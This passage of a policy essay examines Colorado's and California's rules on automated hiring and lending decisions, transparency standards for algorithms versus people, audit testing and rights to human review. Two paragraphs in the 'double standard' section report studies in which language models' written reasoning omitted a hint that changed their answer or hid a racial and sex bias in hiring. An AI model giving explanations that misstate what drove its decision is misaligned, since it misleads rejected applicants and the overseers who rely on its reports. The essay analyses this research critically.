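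If the clinic rejects the nurse, it must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days. She can ask which program it used and what kinds of data went into it. She can also have wrong facts about her corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The clinic must offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Before doing so, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

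Lenders don't have to send two notices if the one federal law requires also meets Colorado's requirements. This makes sense, but it also shows how little the state needed to add for loans compared with jobs.

It is uncertain when anyone will enforce the new law. xAI and the Justice Department's case is still open, and in April a judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the old act or its replacement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The state can't act on violations that happen before the judge rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. If the order stays in place, the clinic could ignore the law in January without ever facing a penalty from the state.

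xAI will need new arguments, since the duty it mainly attacked is gone. Businesses have other complaints. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind him. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Some delay seems fair, because firms can't train reviewers to a standard that the state hasn't finished writing.

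### Is it a double standard?

A clinic manager who rejects the nurse may say she seemed less committed than the other candidates. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that we shouldn't demand more transparency from algorithms than we accept from people like this manager. Nobody can inspect how his brain reached the decision, and the reasons he gives may be rationalisations. When we ask people to justify a decision, we expect ordinary reasons, not an account of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should generally have to give the same kind of explanation.

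There is good evidence that the reasons people give for their decisions are unreliable. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was well educated and the other had more street experience. Participants rated education as more important when the man was the educated candidate than when the woman was. They could sincerely have told the woman that she lacked the right qualifications, even though they had adjusted the criteria to suit the man.

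In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard under which we would sometimes require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Automated transport is one of their main examples. One consideration in their favour is that we have a lifetime of experience interpreting other people. If a driver says he didn't see a stop sign because the sun was in his eyes, we know roughly what went wrong and when it might happen again. If an automated car misses the sign because of a few stickers, a similar everyday explanation may not tell us either of those things.

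When Zerilli and colleagues were writing, most algorithms couldn't give reasons in ordinary language. Language models can, so it is now possible to treat a model's reasons like the manager's. But those reasons may not match what produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

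*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same problem in hiring. Karvonen and Marks asked several models to decide which candidates to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so an employer that gave it to rejected candidates as an explanation would have misled them.

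Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may produce more accurate explanations of their decisions. But an employer can't assume this without testing, because an inaccurate explanation can be as fluent as an accurate one.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that people aren't transparent, but this doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are good enough. It could equally be a reason to expect more from people. Their argument is also less relevant to simple scoring systems, where a lender can work out exactly how many points an applicant lost for an unpaid bill. If such a system predicts about as well as a language model, a lender that must give customers reasons should prefer the scoring system.

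### Duties that only software can meet

Karvonen and Marks could change a candidate's apparent race or sex and run the models again, so they didn't have to rely on the models' statements. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make this kind of testing central to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires firms to keep the necessary records. An investigator can then examine the data a firm used to train a program and the outcome it chose for the program to predict.

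People are much harder to test this way. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names like Emily and Greg got about 50% more replies than similar ones with names like Lakisha and Jamal. The study was strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it couldn't show whether any particular employer had discriminated, since each received only a few CVs.

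Suppose an examiner gives the clinic's software 1,000 CVs under the name Emily and the same 1,000 under the name Lakisha. If it selects 520 of the first set and 460 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tests. She couldn't run this test on a manager, because he would soon notice that he was reading each CV twice.

This is the same sort of reason that Harrington gave for banning some pricing programs, but it supports only some duties. It is a good reason to make the clinic keep records, save each version of the software and let an examiner test it with the clinic's own settings. Such a test would be better than New York's impact ratio, which can differ from 1 because the groups' qualifications differ. This reason doesn't support a duty to write the nurse a letter, because a manager could write one just as easily.

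The American rule on credit is therefore the better model for explanations. If the clinic had to give every rejected applicant a specific reason, it would need to spend some time on each, and careful lawyers would probably make the reasons bland. That duty might be too much to ask for 500 applications but more reasonable for five finalists, whether a person or a program chose among them.

### A right to a human decision

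Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts Article 22's premise that the nurse would be better off with a human. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that a general right to a human decision is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, fairness or transparency, because people make mistakes, hold prejudices and conceal their reasons. He would prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy, equality, privacy and fair procedure.

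Research on hiring gives his doubts some support. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had started using a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test, and those who did so more often hired workers who left sooner. This suggests that their exceptions came more from bias or poor judgement than from useful knowledge.

People can also fail to overrule software when they should. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often without the recommendations, but followed severely biased recommendations in up to about 90% of cases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that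 people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also warns that having a human involved can make a bad algorithm look acceptable.

Colorado's law is meant to prevent human reviewers from rubber-stamping automated decisions. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not "default to the system output". These requirements are sensible, but the last is hard to check. A reviewer may agree with the software 98% of the time out of laziness or because the software is right that often. The state could test reviewers by occasionally including cases with known errors, as airport authorities do with baggage screeners.

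For hiring, California has adopted something closer to Huq's view. Its rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, generally require businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this requirement doesn't apply to a tool that a business uses only to assess how well an applicant would perform, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A different weakness is that California's rules cover only software that replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by involving someone who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the result.

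Human review is easier to defend when the applicant has something new to say. In the hiring studies, people had to second-guess software, mostly without hearing from the candidate. The nurse might explain that the two-year gap in her CV was for cancer treatment, a possibility the software's designers had not considered. Appeals can also change decisions in other fields. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a US programme for older Americans, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. According to the health research group KFF, patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the ones they reconsidered. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the other refusals may have been correct, but many people probably gave up on care they should have had.

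Those insurers used both staff and software, and a patient needed the appeal whichever had refused her. The nurse would need one too if a manager had made the decision, because managers can also misread a gap in a CV. A right to have new evidence considered should therefore cover human decisions, at least for loans and medical care, where firms already keep a file on each case. The review needn't always involve a person. If the unpaid phone bill belonged to the loan applicant's flatmate, the bank can delete it and run the program again.
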